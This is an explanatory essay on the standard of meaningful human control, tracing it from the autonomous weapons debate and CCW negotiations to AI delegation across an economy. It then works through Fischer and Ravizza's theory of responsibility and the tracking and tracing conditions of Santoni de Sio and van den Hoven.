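# Meaningful human control and economy-wide delegation to AI

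## From control of weapons to control of an economy

Meaningful human control is a standard for judging whether people are still in charge of an automated system and answerable for what it does. It comes from the debate about autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without human intervention once someone has launched them. The standard requires a person to have enough understanding of the system, and enough influence over it, for the result to count as theirs, so merely having a person somewhere in the process is not enough. Philosophers and engineers have since applied the idea to self-driving cars. It is less clear whether the standard still works for results that no single machine produces, such as the state of an industry after many firms have each handed their decisions to AI.

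### A phrase from the weapons debate

The phrase "meaningful human control" goes back to April 2013 and to Article 36, a British campaign group that works on legal limits to weapons. A defence minister had just promised the House of Lords that weapons would "always be under human control". Yet the Ministry of Defence's 2011 doctrine treated it as a small technical step for an unmanned aircraft to fire based on its own sensors, without recourse to a human, and held that this could be entirely legal. Article 36 pointed out in *Killer Robots* (2013) that somebody always sets at least some parameters of a weapon's mission, so a promise of "human control" alone rules out very little. The group asked the government to commit to *meaningful* human control over individual attacks.

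The group set three requirements. First, the people who plan and carry out an attack need adequate information about the target area, why a particular object was identified as a target, the aims of the mission, and the weapon's immediate and later effects. Second, a human operator has to start the attack by a positive act. Third, the people who weighed the information and executed the attack have to be accountable for the outcome. The words "individual attacks" also mattered, because the group held that human control stops being meaningful when a weapon carries out several attacks that each require a separate, timely assessment of the target and its surroundings.

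The standard was meant to exclude the operator who is present but adds nothing. Article 36 (2015) described a person pressing a button when instructed by a computer. Roff and Moyes (2016), in *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Weapons*, a briefing for diplomats, started from two premises. The first is that most people find it unacceptable for a machine to apply force with no human control. The second is that a human who presses "fire" on a computer's cue, without clarity or awareness, does not exercise that control in any real sense.

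*Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) explains more exactly how human control can fail. It borrows an example from the defence analysts Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre, in which a person pushes a button by reflex when a light comes on. That person may lack the information or the options to affect the process. Someone else may have real influence over one part of the process but none over the part that matters more morally. Even a person whose deliberate acts make a substantial difference can lack meaningful control if they cannot respond properly under the circumstances or do not understand what the system can do.

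The standard does not require closeness, though. Horowitz and Scharre (2015), in *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems*, gave the example of a fighter pilot who fires at an aircraft too far away to see. The pilot relies entirely on sensors and processors, has perhaps seconds to decide, and lets computers guide the missile. They still counted this as meaningful human control. They required an informed and conscious decision, enough information to be sure that the act is lawful, and a weapon designed and tested for control, with operators trained to use it. They also warned that a phrase without an agreed definition could become a pleasant-sounding catchphrase.

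Part of the trouble was that it was unclear what humans were supposed to control. *Considering how Meaningful Human Control might move the discussion forward*, a paper from the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), observed that people had begun to drop Article 36's reference to individual attacks. Some then meant control over the weapon system, others over its critical functions, and others over each attack. The institute urged anyone using the term to say what was to be controlled.

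The same difficulty affects the rival expression "human in the loop". *The End of the Loop* (DiNapoli, 2026), a US Army lawyer's case for dropping that expression, gives the example of adaptive cruise control. If the process is the whole drive, the driver is in the loop, because the driver steers and decides when to switch the device on, but if it is only the management of speed and distance, the driver is "on" the loop, watching. The description changes with the definition of the process, even though the car and the driver stay the same. Anyone asking about control of an economy will have to be at least as careful in defining what the process includes.

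### Where the talks stand

Governments have met to discuss autonomous weapons since May 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts arms considered excessively injurious or indiscriminate. Meaningful human control was a major theme of the first meeting. The treaty's 128 member states decide by consensus, so each has a veto.

In September 2026, after three years of work, their group of experts reached a consensus. Italy's delegation to the Conference on Disarmament (2026) described it as agreement on the basic elements for defining these weapons and their use. According to an automatic transcript of the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, the chair said the elements include a requirement for control and human judgement to ensure compliance with the law of armed conflict. The chair also stressed that the elements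 leave open what kind of instrument might contain them.

A December 2025 draft from the treaty's group of governmental experts (CCW GGE, 2025) used the phrase "context-appropriate human judgement and control", which later became "control and human judgment". Neither version includes the word "meaningful". United Nations transcripts record that Greece preferred the earlier wording but accepted the new one, and that Turkey accepted it on the understanding that it creates no new legal standard and does not require constant direct control at every phase of a weapon's use.

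In November the member states met to decide what to do with the experts' text. About 100 of them wanted legally binding rules, while the United States, Russia and Israel were among those opposed, according to Geo News' *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026). Russia objected to the agenda on the first day, and the United States then proposed five years of talks about optional guidelines. NPR's *Killer robots* (2026) reports that negotiators announced a compromise early on 21 November that allows two more years to propose rules, which may be binding or optional. States will "elaborate" an instrument and the experts will report back in 2028, according to Stanciuc's *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (2026).

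Supporters of a treaty still use the original phrase. Days before the compromise, the International Committee of the Red Cross used it in the title of a public appeal, ICRC's *Autonomous weapons* (2026). But thirteen years of diplomacy have not produced a definition that can be applied to other fields without changes, so one has to look for it in philosophy.

### Delegation to AI agents

From here on, "delegation" means giving an AI system a task or decision to handle on one's behalf. The delegator is whoever hands it over, such as a person, a firm or a public agency. A shopper who lets software choose and buy the groceries is delegating, and so is a bank that lets a model decide which loan applications to refuse.

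DiNapoli observes that people rely more and more on automated systems, at work and at home, and cites Meg Leta Jones, who writes on the law of automation, for a list of decisions that people have already automated: which emails to delete, whom to hire, where to shop, and where to drive. AI agents carry out the task as well as making the decisions. In January 2025 OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, released to subscribers an agent called Operator, which used a web browser on their behalf to fill in forms and order groceries.

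Public agencies are moving the same way. In February 2024 the *Washington Times* quoted Craig Martell, the US Defense Department's chief digital and AI officer, as saying he no longer thought it possible to keep a human in the loop for every autonomous decision. DiNapoli repeats the quotation.

Examples like these do not measure how much economic decision-making people have given up. A driver who overrules the suggested route still does part of the deciding, and so does a manager who reads the applications the software turned down.

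In economy-wide delegation, many delegators, deciding separately and often in competition, hand large parts of economic decision-making to AI. Together, their delegations produce aggregate outcomes, which are results that no single delegator chose, such as a price level or the loss of a skill across an industry. The weapons debate seldom had to consider outcomes of this kind.

Red Cross legal adviser Georgia Hinds told NPR that the commander remains accountable for the lawful use of force. She could assume there is a commander because armies have a chain of command. An economy has owners, managers, customers and regulators, but nobody is in charge of all of it.

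### Twenty firms and a lost skill

In a hypothetical example, twenty firms assess storm and fire damage for insurers. Each employs thirty assessors, spread evenly by age, whose careers last thirty years. Each firm trains one newcomer a year, so the trade replaces the twenty assessors who retire annually. Then every firm buys an AI system for routine claims. The systems are accurate and do what their owners want, and any owner can switch its system off at any moment.

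Newcomers, however, learned the trade on routine claims. Without that work, a trainee earns the firm nothing for years, and an owner who needs an experienced assessor can try to hire one from a competitor. So all twenty firms stop training. Fifteen years later, half the assessors have retired. After thirty years none are left, and nobody in the trade can tell whether the systems' assessments are right.

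No owner wanted the trade to run out of experienced people, but each had counted on the others to keep training them. The owners can still switch the AI off, but they now have no one to do the job by hand. An owner who had foreseen the problem and kept training would have supplied only one of the twenty newcomers the trade needed each year, and might well have lost that one to a better-paying competitor.

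It is reasonable to argue either way about whether the outcome was under human control. People freely made every decision that led to it, and the machines did as they were told. But the outcome did not reflect anyone's wishes, and no owner could have prevented it alone.

Article 36 wrote its three requirements for attacks, so applying them here stretches them well beyond their purpose. Each owner meets them for its own system, because it knows what the system does, decided to install it, and answers to the insurers for bad assessments. But nobody meets them for the trade as a whole. No owner knew what the others' choices would add up to. Nobody decided to end training across the trade, which happened through twenty separate decisions to save some money, and it is nobody's job to answer for the combined result.

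People discussing cases like this tend to confuse three questions. The first is about control of a system. Does a firm's software do what the firm wants, and can the firm stop it? In the example, the answer is clearly yes for all twenty firms. The second is about control of an outcome, here the number of people who can still assess a damaged roof. Does that number depend in the right way on what people want, and could anybody change it? The third is about responsibility for an outcome: who should answer for the lost skill, pay to restore it or take the blame?

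The answers can differ. A ministry that made every firm train one newcomer a year would control the number of assessors without controlling any firm's software. Responsibility can also be separate from control, at least in law. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven note that some forms of legal liability require only fairly simple causal control over events, whereas criminal responsibility usually also requires knowledge, intention, capacity and opportunity. A legislature could thus make the twenty firms pay into a training fund on the ground that each contributed to the loss, without deciding whether any of them had controlled it.

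Control of outcomes is the subject from here on. Control of systems and responsibility come in where they bear on it.

A government could probably rebuild one lost trade. The larger worry is gradual disempowerment, which Jan Kulveit and colleagues described in 2025. They argue that as AI replaces people in the economy, the state and culture, these institutions will rely less on human participation and respond less to human wishes. Humanity could permanently lose its influence without any AI seizing power.

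### How far the published framework reaches

The following sections test Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's account of control, which builds on a theory of moral responsibility by the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza. The account has two conditions. Tracking requires that a system respond to the relevant human reasons and facts, and tracing requires that its results lead back to a human being who can answer for them. They applied the account first to weapons and then to self-driving cars.

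Later authors have extended the account from the single car to road traffic, where drivers, manufacturers and public authorities all influence what happens. This is the closest published extension to an economy. DiNapoli extends the standard from the single strike to the whole process by which the US military develops, selects and engages targets, but that process belongs to one department with one chain of command.

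No published work appears to apply the two conditions directly to a market or a whole society. The sections below therefore use this report's own reasoning to extend the test beyond road traffic, except where they cite a source.

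## Guidance control and regulative control

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven built their account of control on Fischer and Ravizza's theory of individual moral responsibility. The theory addresses when a person is morally responsible for an action, so that others can fairly respond with praise, blame, gratitude or resentment. Fischer distinguishes guidance control from regulative control and holds that responsibility requires only guidance control. He rejects the view, which most philosophers had assumed, that the person must have been able to do something else.

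Fischer's reasons come from an old worry about free will. If causal determinism is true, the past and the laws of nature together fix everything anyone does, and perhaps nobody can ever do otherwise. In *Precis of My Way*, Fischer (2010) holds that people's standing as responsible agents should not depend on whether physicists find that the laws of nature hold with 100% or 99% probability. So he looked for a kind of control that people would keep even if only one future were possible.

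### Two drivers

In Fischer's first example, a driver whose car works properly wants to turn right. She signals, turns the wheel and carefully guides the car to the right, though she could have gone left. She has guidance control because she actually guides the car in a certain way, and regulative control because she also has the power to guide it in a different way. *Precis of Responsibility and Control* (2000), a summary of Fischer and Ravizza's 1998 book, calls regulative control a "dual power", since it covers both what the person does and what she could have done instead.

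In Fischer's second example, the driver turns right in the same way, but her steering has a fault that she doesn't know about. If she tried to go anywhere else, the car would veer right along the same path it takes now. She never tries, so the fault has no effect. She still has guidance control, because she steers the car to the right rather than just causing it to go there, as she might by sneezing or having a seizure at the wheel. But she has no regulative control, because the car would have gone right whatever she did.

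Fischer says that in the second case the driver controls the car but does not have control over its movements. She controls the car in the sense that her own decision and steering explain where it goes. To have control over its movements, she would need to be able to make it move differently. Fischer (1982) had drawn much the same contrast in *Responsibility and Control*, where he used "control" only for the freedom to do otherwise and wrote that someone can be "in charge without being in control".

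Outside philosophy, people who have one kind of control nearly always have the other, and Fischer (2012), in *The Frankfurt-Style Cases*, uses this to explain why his opponents' view seems so obvious. On his account, people are responsible because they guided what they did. Since they usually could also have acted differently, it is easy to mistake that ability for the reason they are responsible.

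### Responsibility without alternatives

The seventeenth-century philosopher John Locke described an earlier case similar to the second driver's. He imagined a man in a room that, unknown to him, is locked. The man thinks about leaving but decides to stay for his own reasons. According to Locke, he stays voluntarily, although he could not have left.

Fischer admits that the example does not remove every alternative. The man could still have decided to leave and tried the door, just as the second driver could have tried to steer left. Someone who thinks responsibility requires alternatives can say these are the ones that count. A reply needs a case in which the person could not even have *decided* differently.

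Frankfurt (1969), in *Alternate Possibilities and Moral Responsibility*, challenged the principle that people are morally responsible only for actions they could have avoided. He began with a case in which Jones decides to do something, and then someone threatens him with a terrible penalty unless he does it. If Jones is so stubborn that the threat has no effect on him, he is as responsible as he would have been without it. If he panics, forgets his earlier decision and acts from fear alone, he is not responsible for the act. In a third version, Jones takes the threat seriously and would have given in to it, but acts only on his earlier decision. Frankfurt holds him fully responsible, because the threat did not lead him to act.

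An opponent can reply that even this Jones could have defied the threat and taken the penalty. So Frankfurt changed the story. A man called Black wants Jones to do a certain thing but prefers not to intervene unless he has to. He watches while Jones makes up his mind. If Jones were about to decide against Black's wishes, Black would make him decide the other way, perhaps with hypnosis or by manipulating Jones's brain. Jones decides for his own reasons to do what Black wants, so Black does nothing. In Fischer's version, Black has put a device in Jones's brain and programmed a computer to make him vote for Ronald Reagan if he shows any inclination to vote for Jimmy Carter, but Jones votes for Reagan on his own.

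In ordinary cases of hypnosis or compulsion, the thing that takes away a person's alternatives also produces the action, so it is hard to tell which of these two effects excuses the person. Frankfurt's example separates them. Black's readiness to intervene removes Jones's alternatives, but because Black never intervenes, Jones does the same thing, for the same reasons, as he would have done without him. Frankfurt concludes that it would be "quite gratuitous" to give any weight to Jones's lack of alternatives, since it does nothing to explain what he did. He proposes a weaker principle, that a person is not responsible if he acted *only because* he could not have done otherwise. A machine or a natural force could also play Black's role.

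Fischer later narrowed the claim in *The Irrelevance of Counterfactual Intervention* (2012). He discusses a man who breaks a promise for personal gain, knows that this is wrong, and would have done it even if he had thought it permissible. The man's knowledge does not explain his action, yet it makes him more blameworthy. Fischer therefore accepts that a fact that plays no part in causing an action can affect how much someone is to blame and what exactly they are responsible for. He maintains only that such a fact cannot determine whether they are responsible for anything at all. This is a considerable concession if the argument is applied to outcomes, because it leaves open whether Jones, who is responsible for something, is responsible for a particular result that would have happened anyway.

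### What guidance control consists of

If alternatives are not the test, the test has to be something in how the action actually came about. Fischer calls this the "mechanism", meaning only the way a person came to act. Ordinary deliberation is one mechanism and electrical stimulation of the brain is another. He and Ravizza define a person as having guidance control of an action if it comes from a mechanism that is the person's own and is moderately responsive to reasons. Having a general capacity to respond to reasons isn't enough. As Fischer told the magazine 3:AM, the behaviour has to come from that capacity.

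To test whether a mechanism responds to reasons, one holds it fixed and imagines different reasons. Jones decided by ordinary deliberation. Had he learned something damning about Reagan, the same kind of deliberation would have led him to another choice. Black would then have stepped in, but that possibility does not count because the decision would have come from Black's device, which is a different mechanism. The test is about how Jones's deliberation works, so he can pass it even though he could not have done otherwise.

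"Moderately" covers two standards, which Todd and Tognazzini (2008) set out in *A Problem for Guidance Control*. One is for recognising reasons, which Fischer and Ravizza call receptivity. There must be a range of possible situations in which the same mechanism operates and the person sees sufficient reason to act differently. These situations must form an understandable pattern, and some of the reasons must be moral. Todd and Tognazzini give the example of someone who buys a concert ticket for $50 and would presumably see that $5 million was too much. If the same person could not see that $6 million was too much, their grasp of prices would be badly flawed, and one would hesitate to call them responsible for the purchase.

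The standard for acting on reasons, or reactivity, is much lower. It requires only one possible situation in which the same mechanism operates, the person recognises a sufficient reason to act differently, and the person acts differently for that reason. Fischer and Ravizza justify this by saying that reactivity is "all of a piece", meaning that a mechanism that can react to one reason for doing otherwise can react to any.

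This low standard has awkward results. The philosopher Alfred Mele described a man called Fred whose fear of going out is so strong that he has not left his house for ten years and misses his daughter's wedding. He would have left if the house had been on fire, so his mechanism can react to a reason, and he counts as responsible for staying at home. Fischer and Ravizza (2000), replying to Mele in *Replies*, accepted this but denied that Fred is to blame. For them, "responsible" means only that someone is a suitable candidate for praise, blame and similar reactions, and whether anyone should actually react in that way is a further question. Fischer (2006), in *The Free Will Revolution (Continued)*, was open to a stricter standard under which Fred would not count as responsible.

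Responsiveness to reasons is not enough for guidance control, because someone could secretly manipulate a person's brain so that the person still responded sensibly to reasons. Fischer and Ravizza therefore also require that the mechanism be the person's own. They hold that people make a mechanism their own by taking responsibility for it, usually as part of a moral upbringing. People must see that their choices affect the world and accept that others may fairly respond to those choices with attitudes such as gratitude and resentment. These beliefs must be suitably based on evidence, so merely professing them is not enough.

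In a hypothetical case, a manager cannot choose between two equally good applicants, so she tosses a coin. A coin toss does not respond to reasons. But the manager chose to use it, would not have done so if one applicant had been clearly better, and knows that the loser may ask her to justify the decision. She has made this way of deciding her own, so she cannot blame the coin for the result. If a colleague had instead hypnotised her into picking the same applicant, she would not have made that way of deciding her own.

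In this case, the manager's decision to toss the coin is responsive to reasons, though the toss itself is not. Fischer and Ravizza treat drunkenness similarly. Someone who drinks too much may be unable to respond to reasons by the time they do harm, but can still be responsible because of how they got into that state. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's tracing condition adapts this idea to machines.

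Because ownership depends on how people see themselves, two people with equally little power over a result can differ in guidance control. *Replies* describes a sailor who knows that his rudder is broken and becomes passive about where the boat goes. Fischer and Ravizza say that he lacks the "self-engagement" that responsibility requires. The second driver cannot change her direction either, but she doesn't know this and keeps steering. If she learned of the fault and stopped trying to steer, she would be in the sailor's position.

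Mele also imagined a philosopher called Phil who becomes convinced that nobody is ever truly responsible, and so does not regard himself as a fair target for resentment. Under Fischer's original account of ownership, this belief is enough to make Phil not responsible, which seems far too easy a way to escape responsibility. In 2006 Fischer said he was willing to drop the requirement that people accept reactions like resentment as fair, and to keep the other two requirements.

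### Objections and replies

Peter van Inwagen, who defends the link between responsibility and alternatives, argued that Frankfurt's cases do not refute it. As Fischer's 1982 paper reports the argument, a person is responsible for a particular event or a general state of affairs only if he could have prevented it. Van Inwagen also holds that events with different causes are different events. If the computer had made Jones vote for Reagan, that would have been a different event from the vote he cast on his own. So Jones could have prevented his actual vote, and he is responsible for it. He could not have prevented the general fact that he votes for Reagan in one way or another, so he is not responsible for that fact. Holding him responsible for it would mean holding him responsible for the fact that either he votes on his own or the computer makes him. That would be as unreasonable as holding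 him responsible for the fact that either he votes on his own or two plus two is four.

Fischer doubts the rule about events. If the Japanese emperor had ordered the attack on Pearl Harbor in slightly different words, it would hardly have been a different attack. His better reply works even if the rule is right. When people say that someone could have done otherwise, they mean that the person could have done something else deliberately, as a result of their own reasoning. If the computer takes over, a different event occurs, but Jones does not bring it about in that way, so the possibility of that event does not show that he was able to do otherwise.

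This reply is convincing about Jones's own act of voting. It is much weaker against the other half of van Inwagen's argument, which concerns general facts that would have held whatever one did. Fischer and Ravizza do extend guidance control to some consequences that the person could not have prevented, and those cases are very relevant to competition between firms.

A related objection is that Black never removes every alternative. He needs some sign of what Jones is about to decide, such as a blush or a twitch, and Jones could have shown a different sign. Fischer calls a possibility like this a "flicker of freedom" and considers it too weak to support responsibility. He imagines someone who has no alternatives at all and supposes, for the sake of argument, that this lack of alternatives keeps the person from being responsible. He then adds the possibility of an involuntary blush, which would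 have prompted a neurosurgeon to intervene. It is hard to believe that this possibility could make the person responsible, and Fischer compares the idea to alchemy.

Other critics pose a dilemma. If the sign guarantees what Jones will decide, the example assumes that his decision is causally determined, and the two sides disagree about whether people are responsible for determined decisions. If the sign doesn't guarantee it, Jones can still begin to decide differently after Black has concluded that he needn't intervene. In *The Frankfurt-Style Cases*, Fischer answers the first half by concluding only that, if Jones's decision is determined and he isn't responsible for it, the reason is not that he lacked alternatives. Whether determinism undermines responsibility in some other way needs a separate argument. For the second half, he relies on other philosophers' more elaborate examples, in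 which he thinks only flickers remain. He concedes that no example removes every alternative and that the cases suggest his conclusion without proving it. He reports that by 2012 the debate had gone on so long that some journals had decided to publish no more articles on these cases.

Even if Fischer's opponents are right about flickers, these alternatives are of little use to people who want control over outcomes. Those people want an alternative that would change the outcome, and Jones's possible twitch would not have changed who got his vote.

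Todd and Tognazzini challenge the definition of guidance control itself, leaving aside the question of alternatives. They imagine that Tony slaps you to amuse his friends. Tony recognises everyone else's pain as a reason not to slap them, but for some reason he cannot recognise yours. Fischer and Ravizza do not require people to recognise every reason, and Tony recognises so many others that he seems to meet their standard for recognising reasons. He also meets their standard for acting on reasons, because he would hold back from slapping someone else. So Tony has guidance control when he slaps you, yet it seems unfair to blame him for ignoring a reason he could not see.

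If Tony's blind spot is so strange that his pattern of recognition is not understandable after all, then he is not responsible for slapping a woman called Jessica either, even though he sees that her pain counts against it. Todd and Tognazzini consider three changes to Fischer and Ravizza's account. Fischer and Ravizza could claim that anyone who can recognise one reason can recognise them all, which is hard to believe. They could limit this claim to reasons of the same type, but Tony might be blind to a whole type, such as reasons involving pain. Todd and Tognazzini prefer the third change, which adds a requirement that the person be able to recognise the actual reason against the act.

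Fischer has little reason to resist this objection. Todd and Tognazzini credit him with being the first to notice a version of the problem, and he had already said in 2006 that he could adjust the account of responsiveness without giving up his main claims. Their objection still exposes a weakness that matters beyond Tony's case, which is that a process can respond well to reasons in general and miss the one that matters in a particular situation.

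### Answering for an act and having a say in the future

Fischer thinks the value of guidance control lies in self-expression. On his theory, people can have this control without being able to change what happens, so its value can't be that they make a difference to the world. He compares a person who acts freely to an author writing part of the story of their own life. In *The Irrelevance of Counterfactual Intervention*, he gives the example of pilgrims following a medieval guide's route from Le Puy in France to Santiago de Compostela in Spain. They can find the journey deeply meaningful even though the route is laid out for them. He thinks people could likewise be accountable for how they walk through life even if only one path were open to them.

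But pilgrims want to get to Santiago, whereas people who ask to keep control of their economy or their government are usually worried that they might be heading somewhere they don't want to go. They want to be able to turn round, which requires regulative control. Passengers in the second driver's car might well agree that she is responsible for turning right and still want someone to fix the steering.

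The owners of the twenty claims firms are in a similar position. Each decided to stop training newcomers for their own reasons, would have decided differently if the costs had been different, and can be asked to justify the decision. Each therefore had guidance control over what their own firm did, though none could have saved the trade alone. Fischer devised guidance control to explain responsibility for one's own acts, and it explains why each owner should answer for theirs. This does not show that it also captures what people want when they ask to stay in control of a shared future.

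## Tracking and tracing for a single system

Fischer and Ravizza's theory is about how one person comes to act. To apply it to machines, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven had to widen the idea of a mechanism, relying on philosophers of mind who argue that human thinking extends beyond the brain into tools and surroundings. On that view, a car or a weapon that selects actions on someone's behalf can be part of the mechanism through which that person acts. One can then ask whether the machine responds to reasons and whether it is the person's own, as Fischer and Ravizza asked about deliberation.

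Responsiveness to reasons becomes the tracking condition, and ownership becomes the tracing condition. A system must meet both to be under meaningful human control. The system includes the machine, the people who operate it, and the interfaces they use.

### Tracking

The word "tracking" comes from the philosopher Robert Nozick, who used it in 1981 to explain what knowledge is. Philosophers had traditionally defined knowledge as a true belief held for good reasons. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven use a tennis match to show that this definition is too weak. A viewer watches Roger Federer come close to beating Rafael Nadal in a Wimbledon final and goes to make coffee. The viewer comes back to see Federer serve at match point, switches off the television and concludes that he has won. But rain had stopped play, and the BBC was showing the previous year's final, which Federer had also won against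 Nadal. The real match later resumed, and Federer won. The viewer had good reasons for a true belief but did not know who had won, because the belief was true by luck.

On Nozick's account, a person knows something only if four things hold:

1. It is true.
2. The person believes it.
3. If it were false, the person would not believe it.
4. If it were true, the person would believe it, even if other circumstances were somewhat different.

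The viewer's belief fails the third requirement. If Federer had lost the real match, the viewer would have seen the same old footage and still believed that he had won.

The same kind of test applies to machines. Suppose a commander uses some method to find out whether there are children at a target. The method tracks the presence of children if it would report them when they were there and would not when they weren't.

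Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven apply this to an image classifier that learned to tell photographs of wolves from photographs of huskies. It labelled new photographs correctly, but only by checking for snow, because most of the wolves in its training photographs stood in snow and the huskies did not. Nozick's two conditionals expose the fault:

- *If the animal were not a wolf, the classifier would not label it a wolf.* This is false, because the classifier would label a husky in the snow a wolf.
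- *If the animal were a wolf, the classifier would label it a wolf, whatever the background.* This is also false, because it would label a wolf on green grass a husky.

The classifier was tracking snow. This was not evident from its good results, which would have continued as long as people kept photographing wolves in snow and huskies elsewhere. One can find out what a system tracks only by varying the circumstances and seeing how its output changes.

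A machine that people use to act, and not only to find things out, has to track their reasons as well as the facts. Suppose the people at the target turn out to be not children but young men carrying explosives, whom the commander might lawfully attack. A system under her control would register the new facts and adjust its behaviour to her new reasons. A weapon that detected children perfectly and fired anyway would track the facts but not her reasons.

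The tracking condition therefore requires a system to be "demonstrably and verifiably" responsive to the relevant human moral reasons, however many layers of software separate a person from the final effect. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven allow for probabilistic systems and say that people may have to set a reasonable threshold for reliability. The threshold can vary. For example, they expect a robot in healthcare to respond more readily to signs of distress than a service robot in a shop. Changing the surroundings can also help, since a machine that handles some situation badly may track well enough in a place where that situation never arises.

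The tracking condition requires a system to respond to the relevant reasons, but deciding which reasons are relevant, and whose, is a moral judgement that the definition leaves open. Two people can accept the condition and still disagree about whether a particular machine meets it, because they disagree about what it should respond to.

### Tracing

When a driver is too drunk to brake in time, his responsibility for the accident traces back to his choice to drink, which he made knowing that he would be driving. If someone had secretly drugged his tea, responsibility would trace back to that person instead.

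The drunk driver's case only requires looking back through one person's choices, but a case involving a machine requires looking at many people and at other devices. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven discuss pilots whose aircraft have collision avoidance systems, which can steer a plane out of danger faster than a person could. A pilot should check beforehand that the equipment will allow him to do what he should. If he could have checked but didn't, and the system later leaves him unable to avoid a collision, he may be responsible because of that earlier failure. But his check depends on the work of engineers, inspectors and mechanics. If one of them failed and the pilot did nothing wrong, responsibility may lie with them or with the designers.

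The tracing condition requires at least one person involved in designing, programming, operating or deploying the system who meets two sub-conditions:

- **Understanding the system.** The person understands, or is in a position to understand, what the system can do and what effects its use may have.
- **Seeing that one is accountable.** The person understands, or is in a position to understand, that others may legitimately hold them to account for those effects.

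These closely match Fischer and Ravizza's requirements for ownership.

The same person has to meet both sub-conditions. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven show why with a case in which nobody means any harm. The programmers of an autonomous weapon know its limits well but don't feel responsible for its use, because they assume that commanders will make the moral decisions. The commanders accept that these decisions are theirs, but they have too little training or experience with the weapon and overestimate its capabilities. Together, the two groups have the knowledge and the sense of responsibility that tracing requires, but no individual has both, so the weapon is outside meaningful human control.

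Tracing matters before an accident as well as afterwards, when people look for someone to blame. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven say it is meant to ensure that someone is both able and motivated to prevent bad outcomes. No one is in that position when the programmers could predict an accident but don't think preventing it is their job, while the commanders accept that job but can't see the accident coming.

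Giving commanders a formal duty to assess an autonomous weapon before using it isn't enough, because they may be unable to do it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven cite Dan Saxon, a former war crimes prosecutor, on what a commander would have to consider, including the weapon's accuracy, whether it can comply with the law where it would be used, whether staff could switch it off at once, whether the enemy could tamper with it, and how well its operators are trained. Commanders who depend on computers may also feel less responsible for the results, even if the rules hold them responsible.

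The same gap can occur in civilian life. *Meaningful human control as reason-responsiveness* (Mecacci and Santoni de Sio, 2019) describes car makers who know the limits of their automated driving system but use terms and conditions to shift all responsibility to the driver. The driver accepts the responsibility and badly overestimates the car or their own ability to take over in time.

Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues (2021), in *Meaningful human control*, consider an employer that uses AI to score video interviews. The employer sets the passing score, and the software lists the candidates for the next round without explaining the scores. The employer might fully accept that rejected candidates can complain to it, and still have no way to understand why the software rejected them. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues propose that a person's responsibility should match their ability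 and authority to control the system. Otherwise an organisation could appear to satisfy tracing by naming a responsible person who has no power over the result.

### Controlled systems with bad purposes

A system can meet both conditions while someone uses it to do wrong. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven imagine a commander who knows that her autonomous weapon cannot comply with the laws of armed conflict, but uses it for an unlawful attack to gain a military advantage. Tracing is easy to establish because she understands both the weapon and her own responsibility. They argue that the weapon also meets the tracking condition because, although it does not respond to important moral reasons, it responds to her reasons and to the features of its surroundings that matter for her plan.

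They accept this result because they treat meaningful human control as necessary for a system to be morally good, but not sufficient, since the person in charge may be wicked. They would also say that a machine was not under meaningful human control if it efficiently achieved something worthwhile without responding to human reasons.

### Whose reasons, and which ones

The tracking condition requires a system to respond to human reasons, but it doesn't specify whose. They could be the operator's, the designer's or the legislature's. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio try to organize these reasons by how closely they bear on what a system does.

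When a car steers right, the driver may intend to steer right, leave the motorway, get home, go to bed early and do well at work the next day. All of these reasons explain the same movement. Those near the beginning of the list are *proximal*, meaning close to the act in time and usually simple. Those near the end are *distal*, meaning further from the act and more general, and they affect it only through more proximal reasons. Social norms and laws are even more distal.

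Whether reasons are proximal or distal depends on their order, not on the actual delay. An operator's intention to steer a vehicle on Mars around a crater would still be proximal even if the vehicle carried it out about 14 minutes later. People can also have distal reasons without proximal ones. A train passenger, for example, plans to arrive by a certain time but has no intentions about braking.

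The distinction between proximal and distal reasons helps to explain what was wrong with a Tesla that crashed in 2016. The car, which was on "autopilot", failed to recognise a lorry crossing the road and drove into it, killing the driver. Tesla said in its defence that the car had behaved according to its limited capabilities and that the driver had not monitored it properly, despite several warnings. The car did follow its driver's commands, and would have stopped if he had braked in time. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio conclude that it was designed to track the driver's proximal reasons but not always his distal ones, which included reaching his destination safely. The car failed to respond to that intention in two ways. It did not detect the lorry, and it did not detect that the driver was in no position to step in, so it never slowed down and pulled over.

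The driver of a manual car turns his wish to get home safely into steering and braking, so the car does not need to track that wish. Once he hands those tasks over, nothing responds to the wish unless the machine does. Delegation therefore makes distal reasons, such as this wish, more important. It also brings in other people's reasons, including those that governments express through laws. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio allow that several parties can control one system, including a company, a society or a state.

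Veluwenkamp (2022) objects that intentions and plans are the wrong things to track. He distinguishes motivating reasons, which are the reasons a person acts on, from normative reasons, which are the reasons that in fact count in favour of an act. Someone who takes an umbrella to work because she believes it will rain has a motivating reason to take it, but she has no normative reason to if it is not going to rain. This distinction is independent of the one between proximal and distal reasons, because people can be mistaken both about what to do this second and about what to do with their lives.

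Veluwenkamp's argument draws on the theory behind the tracking condition, which was supposed to explain why an addict with an irresistible craving isn't in control. She acts on motivating reasons, since she wants the high and believes that the drug will produce it, but she can't respond to the good reasons she has to stop. If motivating reasons were enough, she would count as being in control. Veluwenkamp therefore concludes that a system under meaningful human control has to track normative reasons.

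This is convincing as a reading of Fischer and Ravizza, but it creates a problem for the unlawful attack. The commander has a strong normative reason not to carry out the attack, and her weapon does not respond to that reason. The weapon therefore seems to fail the tracking condition on Veluwenkamp's reading, although Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven say that it passes. Veluwenkamp wants tracking to show whether a system responds to what really matters, whereas they want it to show whose purposes the system serves, and this weapon serves the commander's.

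Veluwenkamp himself raises a further difficulty. According to many moral theories, at least some reasons are *agent-neutral*, meaning they are reasons for everyone. In classical utilitarianism, all moral reasons are agent-neutral, because everyone has the same reason to increase happiness. If that is true, the designer and the operator of a car have the same moral reasons. Knowing that the car tracks those reasons therefore cannot show which of them controls it or should answer for a crash.

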